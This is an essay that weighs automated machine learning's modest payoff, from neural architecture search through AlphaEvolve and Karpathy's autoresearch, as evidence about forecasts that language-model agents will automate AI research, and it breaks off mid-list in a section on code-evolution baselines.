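# What the AutoML record implies for forecasts that language-model agents will automate AI research

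## What AutoML achieved and what is now forecast for research agents

Automated machine learning (AutoML) uses programs to make choices that machine-learning researchers otherwise make by hand, including which model to use, how to structure it, which training settings to use, and how to prepare the data. The programs run many trials and score each one. AutoML drew the most attention between about 2016 and 2021, when Google and others devoted large amounts of computing power to it.

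Research agents now do a growing share of the work in AI research. These are language models that plan, write code, run experiments and read the results over many steps. Several people and companies forecast that such agents will do much or all of AI research within a few years. Some doubters point to AutoML, which also aimed to automate part of AI research but changed the work of leading researchers only a little. Others reply that the two technologies are too different for the comparison to be very useful.

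### Training, scores and settings

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, researchers feed it examples in batches and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to bring its outputs closer to the right answers. A network can do well on its training examples and badly on new ones, so researchers hold some examples back and compare candidate networks by their score on these, called the validation score. Picking the highest scorer favors networks that scored well on that particular set partly by chance, so careful researchers keep a separate test set for one final measurement.

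Before a neural network is trained, somebody has to choose its hyperparameters and its architecture. Hyperparameters are training settings such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) and the batch size (how many examples go into a step). The architecture is how many layers the network has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. Hyperparameter optimization automates the first choice, and neural architecture search automates the second. Li and Talwalkar (2018), in *What is neural architecture search?*, treat architecture search as a special case of hyperparameter optimization, since both look for a configuration that scores well on some task.

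They divide any such search into a search space (the candidates the program can propose), a method for choosing which candidates to try, and an evaluator that scores them. Evaluation usually costs the most money because the simplest way to score an architecture is to train it in full, and a search may need thousands of scores.

### One search, step by step

The search that made the field famous came from Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a network to classify the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. In its simplest version the loop ran like this:

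1. Zoph and Le wrote down the options for each layer. A layer of an image network applies a set of filters, small pattern detectors that slide across the picture. The filter height could be 1, 3, 5 or 7, the width likewise, and the number of filters 24, 36, 48 or 64. That makes 64 options per layer, so a 15-layer network has 64<sup>15</sup>, or about 10<sup>27</sup>, possible versions, before counting the ways in which earlier layers can feed later ones.
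2. A small second network, the controller, generated a list of choices one at a time, each conditioned on the choices before it. The finished list described one candidate network.
3. The system built that candidate and trained it for 50 passes through 45,000 images.
4. The system measured accuracy on 5,000 held-back images, took the best of the last five passes and cubed it. Cubing stretches the differences near the top: accuracies of 0.90 and 0.95 become rewards of about 0.73 and 0.86.
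5. The reward adjusted the controller's weights, and the controller generated the next list.

The adjustment in step 5 is the part that makes this a guided search. Write $p_\theta(k)$ for the probability that a controller with weights $\theta$ generates the list for candidate *k*, which is the product of the probabilities of the single choices on that list. After a batch of *m* candidates the weights move in the direction

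$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(R_k-b)\,\nabla_{\theta}\log p_\theta(k)$$

where $R_k$ is the reward of candidate *k* and *b* is a running average of earlier results. In words: every choice that went into an above-average network becomes more likely next time, and every choice that went into a below-average network becomes less likely. The rule has no term for why a network did well. A good choice and a bad one inside the same candidate get the same credit, and only a large number of trials separates them.

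Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). Later surveys put the time this took at 28 days (*AutoML*, 2019) or two weeks (*Neural Architecture Search*, 2023), equivalent to about 60 or 30 years of continuous work on a single GPU.

The search produced strong results, with some human help. The basic search found a 15-layer network with a test error of 5.50%. Zoph and Le then allowed two pooling layers (which shrink the image partway through) at positions they had picked, and grouped the layers into blocks to keep the search manageable, which lowered the error to 4.47%. Adding 40 filters to every layer by hand lowered it to 3.65%. The closest comparable hand-designed network, a DenseNet, had an error of 3.74%, and a leaner DenseNet had 3.46%, so the search rivaled but did not clearly beat the best human designs on images. It did beat them on Penn Treebank,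 a small language-modeling test, where its design reached a perplexity (roughly, how uncertain a model is about the next word) of 62.4 against a previous best of 66.0.

### What Google promised and what people adopted

In May 2017 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented AutoML at the company's developer conference. In the accompanying post, *Making AI work for everyone*, he hoped that within three to five years it would let "hundreds of thousands of developers" design neural networks for their own needs, which he said a few PhDs could do at the time. In an e-mail quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence*, he also suggested that AutoML "could accelerate the whole field". Zoph and Le laughed when the magazine asked whether they were on track to put themselves out of a job. Today's forecasts for research agents are closer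 to Pichai's suggestion of faster progress than to his hope for wider access.

The compute needed for architecture search, the obvious obstacle in 2017, fell fast. A 2018 method called ENAS let candidate networks share weights, so the system no longer had to train each one from scratch, and according to *AutoML* it finished a CIFAR-10 search in about 10 hours on one GPU. Beating hand-designed networks was harder. When Li and Talwalkar compared results at the end of 2018, the best searched network on CIFAR-10 had an error of 2.13%, against 2.31% for the best hand-designed one, but finding it had taken more than 1,000 GPU-days. The searches that used little compute all produced networks with higher error than the hand-designed one. On Penn Treebank, a hand-designed model had reached a perplexity of 54.4, eight points lower than the 2016 search and lower than every searched model in the comparison.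 Li and Talwalkar recommended taking a good existing architecture and spending the compute on tuning its hyperparameters. But they noted that some searched networks were far smaller than the hand-designed one at similar accuracy, which matters on a phone.

Efficiency is also where architecture search had its best-known success. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, searched for a small image network using a score that rewarded accuracy and penalized computation:

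$$\text{accuracy} \times \left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{target}}\right)^{-0.07}$$

With a target of 400 million operations per image, the search produced a network with 5.3 million weights that classified 77.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly. ResNet-50, a widely used hand-designed network, has 26 million weights and classified 76.0% correctly. Searching directly for a large network would have required far too much compute, so Tan and Le scaled up the small one with their own rule, which multiplies depth by 1.2, width by 1.1 and image resolution by 1.15 for each doubling of compute. The largest network in the resulting EfficientNet family matched the best existing accuracy, 84.3%, with 8.4 times fewer weights. It is hard to say how much of that saving came from the search, because the scaling rule also improved hand-designed networks when Tan and Le tried it on them. EfficientNet became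 a common choice for image tasks.

Other searches found smaller components. *Primer* (2021) describes a search for better versions of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. The most effective change it found was simply to square the output of ReLU, a function common in transformers that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Nvidia later used squared ReLU in its Nemotron-4 language models. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) reports a search over short programs for a better optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors. The search, followed by some selection and simplification of the winning programs, produced Lion, which needs less memory than the standard optimizer, Adam, because it stores only one running average per weight. Google has used Lion to train the model that predicts clicks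 on its search ads. The paper also lists settings where Lion's advantage is small or not statistically significant.

This list does not include the transformer, which a group at Google designed by hand in 2017, the year of Pichai's announcement. The large gains of the following years came mostly from people making transformers bigger and training them on more data. The Primer search started from the transformer and made small improvements to it. Jack Clark, in *Automating AI Research* (2026), names the transformer and the mixture-of-experts design (in which only part of a network is active for any one input) as examples of the rare human ideas that change what is possible. Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic and expects automated research soon, so he has no particular reason to overstate human ingenuity.

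AutoML research did continue after 2021, however. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and collecting rewards, human experts have traditionally written the rule that converts experience into updated weights. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, used a machine to discover such a rule and published the result in *Nature*. They ran a large population of learners, each in its own environment, and a shared meta-network produced the updates for all of them. The meta-network was random at first, so the updates were useless. The system then repeatedly measured how well the learners did and adjusted the meta-network to make them do better.

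A rule trained this way on 57 Atari games also worked on sets of games that were not used to discover it, and across the benchmarks the discovered rules matched or beat the best existing methods. Training on more environments, and more varied ones, made the rule stronger. Five years earlier, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had tried a similar idea with toy environments in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* and reached only what they called "non-trivial performance" on Atari. This line of AutoML work therefore improved greatly after most outsiders had stopped paying attention. People still chose the environments, the measure of success and the form of the meta-network.

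"Modest payoff" is a fair label for AutoML's record. Automated search produced components that people went on to use, some of them in commercial systems, but researchers still chose the problems, and the ideas that moved the field furthest in those years came from people. AutoML still brought real gains, such as an image network several times smaller than its rivals, and Zoph and Le could already describe hyperparameter optimization as widely used in 2016. Nobody has measured how fast the field would have moved without AutoML, so the label is a judgment, and Pichai's suggestion about accelerating the whole field is unconfirmed rather than refuted. However, an effect of the size he seemed to have in mind should have been hard to miss.

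### Four claims about research agents

People who talk about AI automating AI research may mean any of these:

1. Agents can do some research tasks.
2. The use of agents makes AI capabilities improve faster.
3. Agents can do all of the research, with no people involved.
4. The gains compound: better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, round after round.

Each of these could be true while the next one down is false, and the published forecasts attach to them unevenly.

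The claim that agents can do some research tasks is the best supported of the four, and one forecast based on it has already reached its deadline. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, announces that the company has met this goal. By an intern OpenAI means a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI judged its success by its own metrics, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. The agents also still need considerable direction. In OpenAI's data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

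Faster AI progress is easy to confuse with labor uplift, which is how many times more research work people get done with AI than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve as a result. Uplift can be far larger than acceleration. If half of a project's time goes to waiting for training runs, even instant, perfect coding can at most double its pace. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its counts of code and experiments, but it also reports a widespread impression among staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". Clark writes that AI is "massively speeding up the humans" who build it, which on its face is a statement about uplift. Neither document gives a date by which AI progress should be a specific number of times faster. Pichai made the same claim of faster progress for AutoML in 2017, and it is about as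 loosely specified now as it was then.

In his May 2026 essay, Clark puts the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more and, if pressed for a number for 2027, at 30%. He describes the event near the start as a system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously, and near the end as a frontier model that can train its successor. Either could arrive while people still run the leading laboratories' research, because people might still be better at producing successors, and a model might train its own mostly by following a known recipe. Anyone scoring the forecast in 2029 will have to decide how much it matters if people still run that research.

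Clark's argument for the number is that most progress in AI comes from unglamorous engineering, in which people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and scale again, and that agents have become good at the pieces of that work. On one test that Anthropic uses, speeding up the training code of a small language model, the average speedup its models achieved rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. On a harder test, in which agents train small open models further to improve their scores, the best agents in spring 2026 got 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions made by human professionals. Clark concludes that AI can automate most or perhaps all of AI engineering. He is less sure about research, because he thinks it needs some creativity that AI systems had not yet shown in a major way, so he does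 not expect the event in 2027. He says that if it has not happened by the end of 2028, that will point to a basic deficiency in the current approach that human invention will have to fix.

Skeptics cite architecture search as a warning, but Clark sees it as a first step. He describes it as an early version of automating the routine part of research, which involves varying the parameters of an existing experiment.

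People often mention OpenAI's other goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, alongside Clark's forecast. But OpenAI describes the planned system as working "under human supervision", and in September 2026 its staff still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. The March 2028 goal therefore falls somewhere between automating some research tasks and automating all of them. It is also a target with no probability attached, from a company that has reasons to announce ambitious targets. OpenAI did meet its intern goal on time by its own measure, which is some evidence that its targets deserve attention.

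The claim that speedups will compound has the largest consequences and the least precise forecasts. Suppose that each new generation of AI takes twelve months to develop. If agents halve that time once, later generations arrive every six months, which is faster but involves no compounding. If every generation halves the time needed for the next, the intervals are twelve months, six, three and so on, and the whole infinite series adds up to two years. No real process would follow that series to its end, but the example shows why evidence of a one-time speedup, even a big one, is of little use in predicting whether speedups will compound. Full automation would not guarantee compounding either, since the supply of computing power could still limit the pace of research.

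*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at which AI researchers, forecasters and policy specialists discussed the automation of AI research. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted it. Participants with strong views fell mostly into two camps. One expected rapid movement toward a high degree of automation and very advanced capabilities, and the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. The same agents writing the same code could look to the first camp like the start of the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s, and to the second like the switch from paper to spreadsheets. Participants broadly agreed that a compounding scenario is possible and worth preparing for, but not on how likely it is. Toner and colleagues add that new data may not bring the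 camps together, because they start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

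## The argument from AutoML, premise by premise

People who cite AutoML against forecasts for research agents usually do it in passing. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. AutoML had talented researchers, a lot of compute and high expectations behind it.
2. It changed AI research only modestly.
3. Research agents share the features that explain why AutoML changed so little.
4. So forecasters should expect a modest payoff from research agents too.

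This argument is a prediction from a precedent, so its premises can make the conclusion more likely but can't prove it. The conclusion is about the pace of AI research as a whole, so it could still be true even if agents did many research tasks well.

The premise about talent, compute and expectations is meant to rule out the explanation that nobody tried very hard. It is mostly true. In a May 2017 commentary on Zoph and Le, Adrian Colyer, who summarized computer science papers on his blog, asked whether the field was at the start of a "paradigm shift from architecture design to architecture learning" that took about 15,000 times as much computing. By the end of 2018, Li and Talwalkar were complaining that the hype made it hard to answer basic questions, such as whether the specialized search methods worked. Researchers published more than 1,000 papers on architecture search in the few years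 after 2020.

However, the compute was large only by the standards of the time. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), Meta used 16,000 GPUs to train its Llama 3 language models, 20 times as many as Zoph and Le had. Someone who thinks automating research takes far more compute than anyone had in 2017 can reasonably say AutoML was never a full test.

The premise that AutoML changed research only modestly is a judgment, but a fair one.

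### Lambert's recollection

The clearest advocate of the comparison is Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects. In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), he recalls the "immense hype" around AutoML during his PhD, from 2017 to 2022, and says it "never translated into changing my job." He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not enough to take jobs from top AI researchers any time soon. He thinks those researchers are valuable mainly for their intuition and their ability to manage complexity, and less for optimizing or implementing any one thing.

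AutoML takes up only a few sentences of the essay, and Lambert's case does not depend on it. He uses it as one example of his claim that the research AI can automate is too narrow. He also argues that adding more agents in parallel brings diminishing returns, and that people will keep competing for compute. He expects AI to become central to building the next AI, but with enough friction that progress is closer to linear than exponential.

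Lambert's remark about AutoML is one person's memory of his own work. An engineer who put image models on phones in those years might remember AutoML differently. The same essay contains evidence against a close parallel between AutoML and agents. Lambert writes that AI tools are "abruptly transforming engineering and research jobs" and making work in the field faster and more productive. He judged AutoML by whether it changed his job, and by that standard agents had already outdone it by early 2026. His doubts are about how far the change will go.

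Lambert (2026) still held this view six months later in *Where I stand on RSI* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI in a loop). He expects the cycle of designing and testing experiments to become ten times faster in the near future, but doesn't expect the same for coming up with hypotheses or building intuition. He says that foundational, imaginative breakthroughs would change his mind, and he is quite unsure whether the leading labs have already seen some that they haven't made public.

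### The dispute over autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released autoresearch, in which a coding agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model and keeps the changes that help. Kahn's *The Karpathy Loop* (2026), published in Fortune, reported that some critics said he had done little more than rediscover part of AutoML. Latent Space's newsletter issue *Autoresearch* (2026) also connected the project to AutoML, remarking that every AI summer has its "AutoML moment", but welcomed it as a small step toward artificial general intelligence.

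Karpathy replied that neural architecture search as it existed then was "totally useless by comparison", because autoresearch uses a language model that can write arbitrary code, learns from previous experiments and has access to the internet.

The ability to write arbitrary code is the biggest of these differences. The simplest version of the 2016 search had 64 options per layer, while an agent can try something that nobody listed in advance. Internet access is also new, since the 2016 controller could not look up what other people had tried. The controller did learn from previous experiments, but only from their scores. A language model can also read the code and logs and guess why a run went badly.

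Two days after Kahn's article, Karpathy joined a Hacker News discussion of *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch*, a blog post about running the system on 16 GPUs. One commenter had written that most of the autoresearch trend amounted to reinventing hyperparameter tuning. Karpathy called this "wrong and short-sighted", but he granted that without more specific instructions the system seemed to default to something like tuning. He had briefly considered calling the system "autotune".

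Another commenter asked what the agent had done beyond tuning. Karpathy pointed to a recent round of experiments that cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 1.8 hours to 1.65. The agent had mostly tuned settings, but it had also tried new architecture features, some of which helped. The features needed new code, so they weren't just hyperparameters. But Karpathy had told the agent to look for inspiration in modded-nanoGPT, an existing project, so the ideas may well have come from people.

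A third commenter objected, without giving measurements, that Bayesian optimization would have found the vast majority of the changes much faster. Bayesian optimization is an older method that fits a statistical model to past trials to choose the next one.

Karpathy and his critics could both be right, because he was mainly describing what the system can do and they were describing what it had mostly done. For a forecast, the ability matters more, provided that later agents use it. In an earlier Hacker News thread, Karpathy wrote that models seemed "cagy" when a problem was too open-ended. He attributed the lack of novel research about equally to limits in the models and to people's lack of skill in using them. If that is right, the resemblance to AutoML should fade as the models improve and people get better at using them.

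### What agents would have to share with AutoML

The argument depends mostly on the claim that agents share the causes of AutoML's modest payoff. Without a shared cause, AutoML's record would be little evidence about agents, however well funded and disappointing AutoML had been. The shared feature must also help explain the modest payoff. AutoML and research agents both work by trial and error, but so do human researchers, so trial and error can't be what held AutoML back.

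These are the main candidates for a shared cause:

- People decided what the search could propose.
- People chose the score, and a better score did not always mean a more useful model.
- Researchers tested candidates on small, cheap versions of a problem, and the winners may not have been the best choices at full scale.
- Researchers compared their methods with weak baselines, which made the gains look bigger than they were.
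- The automated part was a small share of a researcher's job.
- People built their own ideas about good designs into the search, and in AI such methods have often lost to general ones that use more compute.
- Few researchers used the tools, although this may be a result of the other causes.

Agents could share some of these and not others. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves or other AI systems, gives some reason to think that the scoring problem has carried over. It relates these systems to AutoML and lists the quality of feedback and independent validation among the central constraints. It finds that the systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that studies have not yet shown reliably accelerating improvement.

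The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, doesn't think reliance on scores will hold agents back much. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research has many measurable stand-ins for general progress, such as how well a model predicts text it was not trained on. He adds that an advance found with one measure often helps elsewhere. The transformer's inventors wanted better translation, but their design also worked for text prediction and image generation.

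Patel also reports a finding that suggests another reason for AutoML's small effect. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared datasets and architectures from 2019 to 2026 to see which had done more to improve pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. Better data accounted for more of the progress, mainly because people improved at filtering it and generating synthetic text. Architecture search may therefore have been aimed at the less productive part of the problem. Agents can also work on data, so this limit would not apply to them. The finding is only suggestive, since it concerns language models and much of the period falls after AutoML's peak.

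Timing also matters because the limits of agents can change with each new model, while a controller with 64 options per layer keeps the same options however long it runs. In *State of play of AI progress*, Lambert argued that AI research is too messy to reduce to raising a score. For example, his team had found that a small dataset meant to teach a model to follow instructions also improved its math and reasoning, which he called a lucky find. He was criticizing *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI research speeds up enormously within a few years.

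A commenter on that essay points out that the largest speedups in the scenario come from systems that beat people at the whole job of AI research, including the messy parts, so they would not be narrow in the way AutoML was. The disagreement is then about how long such systems would take to build. The commenter guesses that unassisted human researchers would need roughly three to ten years to get there from superhuman coders. AutoML's record provides very little evidence about that estimate.

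### A strong version and a weak one

The strong version of the argument, set out above, predicts that agents will disappoint. The weak version is only that success at tuning a single score is little evidence of ability to do research as a whole. The weak version could be true even if agents transform the field, but it is a reason to be cautious about results such as the 52-fold speedup of training code that Clark cites when judging whether agents can do all of AI research.

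The weak version is much easier to defend, because AutoML's record alone shows that high scores and modest change can occur together, though not that they usually will.

Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the AI company Baseten, made a similar distinction on Patel's podcast in September 2026 without relying on AutoML. Zhang Yaqi reported his remarks for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. O'Neill separates research with a clear, measurable goal from open-ended science, in which nobody can specify the goal in advance. His example is the origin of GPT. DeepMind had been trying to solve intelligence through games, but Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to predict the next word across large amounts of text. O'Neill attributes that choice to human intuition rather than optimization.

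Success on single scores is still some evidence about automating AI research, because a great deal of that research is engineering, where a score captures much of what matters. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* places AutoML at one end of a spectrum of research automation, in which many partial improvements add up to faster progress. On that view, success on single scores shows that parts of the work are becoming easy to automate, even if other parts are not.

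Lambert's position lies between the two versions. He expects agents to achieve a lot more than AutoML did and a lot less than the boldest forecasters predict.

### How far the record should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Let *T* be the hypothesis that agents will transform AI research, and *M* the fact that AutoML's payoff was modest. Then

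$$\frac{P(T\mid M)}{P(\text{not }T\mid M)}=\frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not }T)}\times\frac{P(M\mid T)}{P(M\mid \text{not }T)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of a modest AutoML record if agents will transform research, divided by its probability if they will not. A ratio of 1 means the record should not change the forecast. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more the record should lower the forecast.

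Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% probability that agents will transform AI research. In the first case, AutoML's record was modest mostly because of its own limits, such as a short list of options per layer, so it would probably have disappointed whatever happens with agents. Say the probability of a modest record is 0.8 if agents will transform research and 0.95 if they won't. The first number is lower because an early attempt was more likely to get somewhere if AI research is easy to automate. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84, which lowers the forecast from 50% to about 46%.

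If AutoML and agents mostly face the same obstacles, and agents are going to overcome them, then the obstacles were probably not so hard and AutoML should have got further than it did. For example, suppose the probability of AutoML's limited progress is 0.3 if agents will automate AI research and 0.9 if they won't. The likelihood ratio is then one third, and the forecast falls from 50% to 25%.

All four probabilities are illustrative, not measured. AutoML's record is just what we should expect if agents are going to disappoint, but skeptics can go wrong by relying on this, because it is true in both cases, at 0.95 and 0.9, and so settles very little. The difference between the cases comes almost entirely from how surprising the record would be if agents are going to succeed, which depends on whether the causes are shared.

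A forecaster who can't tell which case is right can average their probabilities. If the cases are equally likely whether or not agents will succeed, the averages are 0.55 and 0.925, and the forecast falls from 50% to about 37%. The 50% has to be an estimate made without AutoML in mind, because a forecaster who had already lowered it in response to AutoML would be counting the same evidence twice.

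## Who decides what can be searched

One likely reason AutoML's gains were modest is that people chose the search space. If they fill it with designs they already know, a search can at best find a good combination of them. Agents may seem free of this limit because they write code.

### What people built into NASNet

NASNet succeeded Zoph and Le's 2016 search. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) wanted to find a design on the small images in CIFAR-10 and reuse it on the much larger ones in ImageNet. They had noticed that the best hand-designed image networks repeat a small module many times, so they fixed the outer network themselves as a stack of such modules, called cells, and let the search design only the cells. One type of cell keeps the image the same size, and the other halves its height and width.

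Each cell has five blocks, and for each block the controller made five choices:

1. A first input, which could be the output of either of the two previous cells or of an earlier block in the same cell.
2. A second input, from the same options.
3. An operation to apply to the first input.
4. An operation to apply to the second input.
5. Whether to add the two results or place them side by side.

The search could use 13 operations: leaving the input unchanged, eight kinds of convolution (which slides filters across the image) and four kinds of pooling. Zoph and colleagues picked them because they were common in published image networks.

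Block number *b* has *b* + 1 possible inputs, so the number of ways to fill in both types of cell is

$$\left(\prod_{b=1}^{5}(b+1)^2\times 13^2\times 2\right)^{2}\approx 5\times 10^{36}$$

counting some duplicates. That is billions of times more candidates than the simplest version of the 2016 search had. But all of them are stacks of familiar image operations. Attention, the operation at the center of the transformer, was not on the menu, so no amount of compute could have found it.

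The search ran for four days on 500 GPUs. The resulting network classified 82.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published hand-designed network, and needed 28% less computation. Much of the credit belongs to the people who designed the search space. When Zoph and colleagues drew cells from it at random, the results were only slightly worse than with the trained controller, which they took as a sign that they had constructed the space well. After the search, they still had to choose how many cells to stack and how many filters to use. A training technique they developed also significantly improved the final networks.

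### Searching almost raw programs

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) objected to such search spaces in *AutoML-Zero*. They argued that human-designed components bias a search toward human-designed algorithms, and that designing a good space creates new work for the researchers whose time AutoML should save. They tried instead to search over whole learning algorithms, written as short programs using simple mathematical operations.

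Each program had three parts, which set up the memory, made a prediction for an example, and adjusted the memory after receiving the right answer. The instructions came from a list of 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. Real and colleagues deliberately left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. The search started with a population of empty programs. At each step it picked some at random (usually ten), copied the best of them, made a random change to the copy, added it to the population and removed the oldest program.

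Good programs are extremely rare in such a space. For the simple task of fitting a linear formula to data, only about one random program in ten million was acceptable, even after the team had limited the operations to those needed. The largest experiments therefore ran 10,000 processes for five days. Each process could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, so a run could test roughly ten trillion programs or more.

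In one experiment the search rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to change each weight in a network, but the team had allowed only the operations that a two-layer network uses. With a much longer list of operations, the best program distinguished pairs of CIFAR-10 categories with 84.06% accuracy, against 82.22% for a two-layer network trained in the usual way. It used tricks that people had already invented, such as normalizing the gradient and a form of weight averaging. The search could not have discovered convolution, because the allowed operations could not express it.

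Opening up the search space was therefore not enough. AutoML-Zero could propose almost any simple learning algorithm, but it had no built-in guidance about which were sensible, and it needed trillions of trials to find methods that a textbook explains in a few pages.

A language model can write a working linear regression on the first attempt because its training data contains thousands of them. Zoph and colleagues supplied human knowledge through a menu of 13 operations, whereas a language model gets it from an enormous body of human code and text, and nobody has to select it for the task. The model's proposals will still tend to resemble ideas that people have had, but they will cover a far wider range. This built-in knowledge matters more than the freedom to write any program, which AutoML-Zero nearly had in 2020.

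### From one function to a whole program

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, uses a language model to write a single function. A person writes an evaluator, which scores the result, and the rest of the program. The system shows the model some of the best versions of the function so far, and the model writes a new one. The system runs the program with the new version, scores it, and keeps the good versions for later prompts.

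Suppose the task is to pack items of different sizes into as few boxes as possible. A person might fix a procedure that takes the items one at a time and puts each into the box with the highest rating. The model then writes only the formula for the rating. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes systems of this type as evolving a single component within a fixed algorithm.

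AlphaEvolve, which followed in 2025, can change whole programs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe a loop with these steps:

1. A person writes instructions for the task, a starting program and an evaluator.
2. The system builds a prompt that includes earlier programs.
3. Language models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas and a stronger one supplies better ones.
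4. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
5. The system adds the best working programs to a database and draws on it for the next prompts, balancing high scores against variety.

The person also decides which code the models may change. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* distinguishes a block that can change from the fixed code around it.

Google has put several of the results to use. According to Google DeepMind, a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centers recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. A better way of splitting up large matrix multiplications made one part of the code behind Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster. Because that part took up only about 5% of Gemini's training time, the total fell by 1%. AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a routine used in transformers, by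 up to 32.5%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, describes the system as a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. The system also found better rules for managing cache memory in two days, while similar work had previously taken people months.

Nobody could have reached these results by combining options from a short list. But each result improves a component that people had chosen and knew how to score.

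Preparing a problem for AlphaEvolve can take a lot of work. Google DeepMind reports that it set up most of its experiments on open mathematical problems within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use the system for mathematical discovery, reports that experts spent many months working out the constraints and scoring that would lead it to valid solutions. Both accounts may be accurate, since a good version of a problem can take much longer to prepare than a first version.

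### One file and one score

In Karpathy's autoresearch, the agent may edit one file of about 630 lines, which contains a small language model and its training procedure. After each change, it trains the model for five minutes and checks a single score, which measures how well the model predicts text outside its training data. It keeps the change only if the score improves.

Kahn reported that Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, fewer than 3% of those it tried. Together they made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster, so these gains carried over, although five-minute runs may be a poor guide to long ones in general.

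The agent can rewrite anything in the file, including the architecture and the optimizer, but the training data and the scoring are outside it. Excluding the data is a serious restriction if Patel and Han are right that better data contributed more to recent pre-training progress than better architectures did.

Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*, ran a version of the same loop on a single consumer GPU. A single agent improved the score at first but stalled once it had tried the obvious hyperparameter changes. They also tested a team of three specialist agents that worked on the code in turn before each training run. The team was better suited to complex architectural changes, but its code was more likely to fail. The study used GLM-4 series models, and stronger models may not stall so early.

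### Choosing from a list

Li (2026) argues in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* that agents do search for architectures. Two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran 10,469 experiments in 27 days on a system that detects collisions in dashcam videos. Li attributes 94% of the variation in performance to the choice of architecture and 6% to other settings.

But people had listed the architectures beforehand. The agents could choose among six backbones (pretrained networks that turn video frames into features), five designs for combining the features over time and four ways of pooling them, which makes 120 architectures. With three loss functions and a few hundred combinations of training settings, there were 108,000 possible configurations, and the agents tried 2.4% of them.

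The 94% figure is also weak evidence of what the agents contributed. It measures how much results differed between architectures, so it will be high whenever one backbone suits the task far better than the others, whoever or whatever chooses. On a second set of collision videos, Li found that architecture explained 75% of the variation in 31 experiments with randomly drawn configurations and no agent. The 94% figure also depends on the mix of experiments. It comes from 838 experiments and falls to 50% when the analysis includes the same number for each architecture.

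The agents chose well from the list, which is better evidence in their favor. After 50 experiments, their best configuration had an average precision of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for the best of 50 random ones. They settled on V-JEPA 2, the only backbone on the list made for video, although they had spent the first ten days on backbones made for still images.

The agents also went beyond the list at least once, when they proposed combining features from three backbones. The best version of this idea ranked tenth overall. But the agents mostly wrote configuration files, and for much of the project the code silently ignored some of their settings. For example, it used the same pooling method whatever the agents had chosen. Such bugs affected about 8,975 experiments before people fixed them.

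### When people change the problem

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested how much the search method matters compared with the space. They took nine mathematical problems from the original work on AlphaEvolve. In one of them, a program has to fit 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. They gave each of three methods $20 per problem and Gemini 2.5 models:

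- **ShinkaEvolve** is an open-source evolutionary system similar to AlphaEvolve.
- **Plain sampling** sends the model the same prompt over and over, up to 2,000 times, and keeps the best program.
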